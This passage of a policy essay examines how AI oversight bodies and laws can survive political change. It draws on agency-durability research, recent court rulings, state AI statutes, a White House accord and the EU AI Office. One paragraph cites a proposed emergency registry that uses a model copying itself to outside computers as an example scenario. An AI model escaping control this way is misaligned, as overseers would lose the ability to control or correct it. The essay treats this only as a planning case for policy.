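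Medicare has been a political triumph, but Patashnik and Zelizer point out that it did not lead to coverage for other groups, though some of its sponsors had hoped it would. A popular reporting office might likewise never become the strong regulator that much of the safety camp wants.

Regulated companies can become defenders too. Karapin and Vogel, in *Federal Climate Policy Successes* (2023), found that industry fought federal rules on fuel economy and household appliance efficiency in the 1970s but later accepted or supported them. State standards were a major reason, because companies did not want to make a different refrigerator for each state. They asked for a national standard, and in 1987 Congress passed one for appliances that overrode most of the state ones. It also helped that the rules were narrow, saved consumers money and had support from both parties.

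State AI laws put similar but weaker pressure on developers. A company can publish one safety plan for every state, and if it meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. As long as following several laws costs little more than following the strictest one, companies have no urgent need for a national law and little reason to concede much to get one. The appliance makers also always took a common position, according to Karapin and Vogel, whereas the AI labs have disagreed about most of the important bills.

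When companies ask for a national rule, the states may get a bad bargain. Karapin and Vogel mention that the climate bill the House passed in 2009 would have suspended state emissions-trading programmes for five years. Its provisions were so generous that companies might not have had to cut their emissions for 18 years. Industry's acceptance also doesn't last indefinitely. The fuel economy standards remain in law, but in 2025 Congress set the fine for missing them at zero, so carmakers can ignore them.

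### Choosing the design

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, later measured whether limits on a president's control helped agencies last. He analysed 416 agencies with a model that predicts the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a feature with coefficient b multiplies the typical lifetime by e^b if everything else stays the same. The last column below shows this multiplier.

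| Feature | Coefficient | Typical lifetime multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Outside the White House's normal budget review | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| Limits on how many leaders come from one party | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Run by a board or commission | −0.69 | 0.5 |

Compared with agencies that have none of the three features, those with only a board typically last half as long, while those with a board, fixed terms and party limits last about 2.5 times as long. These figures are rough. Only 39 agencies escaped budget review, only 23 had party limits, and the result for fixed terms could fairly easily be due to chance. Congress may also have given these protections to agencies that already had the strongest supporters, although Lewis tried to account for the type of work and the politics of the time.

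An executive order is quicker than a statute, but the next president can cancel it without Congress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Orders are still useful for starting a program that Congress might later put into law, once the program has staff and users.

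The end of the Office of Technology Assessment is the best argument for giving an oversight agency funding that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. The obvious source is a fee on the companies the agency oversees, but an agency that relies on a few companies' fees may become reluctant to upset them. Protected funding also doesn't guarantee survival. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, but in 2025 its acting director turned down three months' funding and tried to dismiss most of the staff, and Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

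The older research is most out of date on appointments, because the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that Congress cannot stop presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The 6–3 ruling overturned a precedent from 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) reports that presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will, with the Federal Reserve as the main exception.

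A fixed term would therefore do little to protect the leaders of a federal AI agency. Party limits may still restrict whom a president can appoint, but a president could dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. The protection was already weaker than it looked, since Lewis cites research that presidents typically gained control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments in about two years.

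States have more freedom, because the ruling concerns the federal constitution. In 2020 California's voters created a privacy agency with a five-member board that four different authorities appoint. They guaranteed it at least $10 million a year and let the legislature amend the law only in ways that further the law's purpose. The agency has since defended itself by lobbying against federal privacy bills that would override California law. A state AI agency could copy most of this design, although Congress could still preempt it.

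A right for citizens to sue is valuable to an alliance that may break up, because a single organisation can then enforce a deadline without persuading any former ally to join it. Reformers in the 1960s and 1970s knew the theory that regulators start out as crusaders and drift towards the industry once the public loses interest. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), Melnick describes how they tried to prevent this in environmental law with detailed rules, strict deadlines, close review by judges and citizen suits, and he concludes that they largely succeeded. Companies spent enormous sums on pollution control, and environmental groups could use the legal fees from one successful case to help pay for the next.

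Citizen suits would be harder to use in AI. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered or face a concrete injury, and few people could show that a missing safety plan had injured them. An author whose book appears in a training set could show injury much more easily. State courts can be more open to suits without such an injury. Melnick also warns that groups which depend on committed donors tend to use apocalyptic language and demonise their opponents, so the organisations best able to defend a law may make the devil shift worse.

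Mandatory audits create a profession with a financial interest in the law. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress required public companies to have outside auditors check their internal financial controls. Large companies still have to do so, but Congress exempted smaller ones in 2010 and gave newly listed ones up to five years' grace in 2012. An AI audit rule could easily be narrowed in the same way, which would be good news for the open-source camp. But audit firms can't be the law's only defenders. Melnick notes that businesses are usually the junior partners in alliances with campaigners, and cannot keep a policy going for long after the campaigners lose influence.

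A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Accelerationists might support an AI law more readily if it had one. Patashnik advises putting short time limits only on programmes that will quickly win strong constituencies, such as dental care for older people, and giving programmes with scattered beneficiaries at least ten years. AI safety rules have scattered beneficiaries.

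A sunset clause gives a law's opponents the same advantage that has helped the opponents of preemption, because the law's supporters have to get it through Congress again. The federal programme on security at chemical plants lost its legal authority this way in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 that month to extend it, and the chemical industry wanted it to continue, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked quick passage in the Senate.

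**Defences against capture.** The remedies for capture that every camp could accept, such as lobbying disclosure and independent evaluators, also help protect a rule after its sponsors stop watching. Deadlines and detailed duties add further protection, because outsiders can spot a missed deadline more easily than an agency that has become too friendly with the companies it regulates. But legislators have to get those details right in advance.

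### The oversight that exists now

The table compares six existing arrangements as of early December 2026. The entries on who would defend them are judgements based on who would lose something.

| Oversight | Legal basis | Outside checks | Who backed it | Who would defend it now | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Decision of the Commerce Department | Voluntary model tests | AI safety camp and large labs, then accelerationist officials under a new name | Labs that want one federal tester, and security agencies | A commerce secretary's decision or a missing budget line |
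| California's SB 53 | State statute | Lawsuits by the attorney general, protection for whistleblowers | AI safety camp and Anthropic | State legislators, safety and consumer groups | Congress or a federal court |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | 72-hour incident reports, fines | AI safety camp, with OpenAI and Anthropic after amendments | The state's new AI office, legislators and safety groups | Congress or a federal court |
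| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Mainly the AI safety camp | Safety groups now, audit firms later | Congress, a federal court, or a state delay to the audits |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Auditors whom the companies hire | The White House and six companies, but no camp as a whole | The White House, while it suits the companies | A new president or a company's withdrawal |
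| EU AI Office | Commission department enforcing an EU law | Fines, market restrictions, complaints from companies that build on a model | AI safety and creator-rights camps | Members of the European Parliament and rights holders | A Commission reorganisation or amendments to the law |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asked Congress to establish it in law. Congress didn't act. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety", and gave it a mission that put more weight on American competitiveness. Lewis might have counted that as a termination, but the institute kept testing models, so part of the programme outlasted the administration that created it, though it lost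 some of its purpose. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have put the centre into law. It is probably the easiest institution for the camps to save together, since none of the four has a strong reason to want it closed.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, longer than any of the other state laws. Only the attorney general can sue for its penalties, so a future attorney general with other priorities could leave it unenforced. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for large developers before its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator with a tested way to fund oversight, since it already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them.

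Illinois went further on audits. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits don't start until 2028, so for the first year no one will earn money from them, and opponents have time to seek a delay. Having three state laws is also less of a safeguard than it appears, because a single act of Congress could end them all at once.

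The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, is the newest arrangement and legally the weakest. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

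Nobody outside the agreement can enforce those dates, but the accord could still make a later law easier to pass. Once six rivals are paying for auditors, they have less to lose from a statute requiring audits, and some might welcome one that made a seventh competitor pay too. A safety group may make the best use of the accord by asking Congress to write its terms into law before anyone withdraws.

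The EU's system looks the most durable. No higher jurisdiction can override it, and changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers* (2026) reports that the Commission's fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. If the investigations go ahead, the AI Office will start building a public record that people can defend or attack. The Office's position inside the Commission is less secure than the law it enforces. The Commission also proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

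### Could durable rules lock in mistakes?

Accelerationists, and some people in the other camps, object that AI changes too quickly for rules that are hard to change. The aviation board, which kept new major airlines out for forty years, is evidence for this objection, and so is the AI Act. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

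Numerical thresholds become outdated especially fast. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less training, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below that threshold. Inflation would have the opposite effect on the law's $500 million revenue threshold, gradually bringing in smaller companies the law was meant to spare. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and the figure stays the same, in ten years it will be worth only about $372 million in today's money.

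Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that policies built on a single forecast are brittle when the future is deeply uncertain. Either people can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or they agree and their plan fails when events turn out differently. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies say in advance what they would do in particular emergencies, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. They could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. A panel of technical experts would choose the scenarios and update them after drills and real incidents, and its membership would rotate to make it harder to capture.

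This would suit camps that disagree about how likely a disaster is, because they would only have to discuss what to do if one began. But rules that can adapt can also be weakened. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's proposals allow the company to lower some safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them. A panel that changes the rules every year would also give lobbyists a new opportunity each time, long after most of the alliance had stopped paying attention.

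So the law should make the agency's existence, its funding, the duty to report and the right to an independent audit hard to change by putting them in the statute. Thresholds, test methods and the list of reportable incidents should go in rules that officials can revise. California and the EU have each tried a version of this. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold itself. California's method is slower and leaves the old definitions in place if legislators don't act, while the EU's is faster but depends on the Commission resisting pressure.

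A compromise would let an independent panel propose loosening or tightening the rules. Its proposals would take effect after 90 days unless the agency published its reasons for rejecting them. Open-source developers could ask the panel to raise the revenue threshold with inflation, and the safety camp could ask it to lower the computing threshold when smaller models became dangerous. Both would have to accept that the panel might sometimes side with the other.

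The objection is strongest against laws that prescribe a particular technique, such as a certain kind of shutdown switch, because engineers may find a better one. It is much weaker against a duty to publish a safety plan and let an auditor check it, since companies can rewrite the plan whenever the technology changes. Waiting can also be hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a dangerous model's published weights, whereas a legislature can amend a bad reporting rule, even if it takes years.
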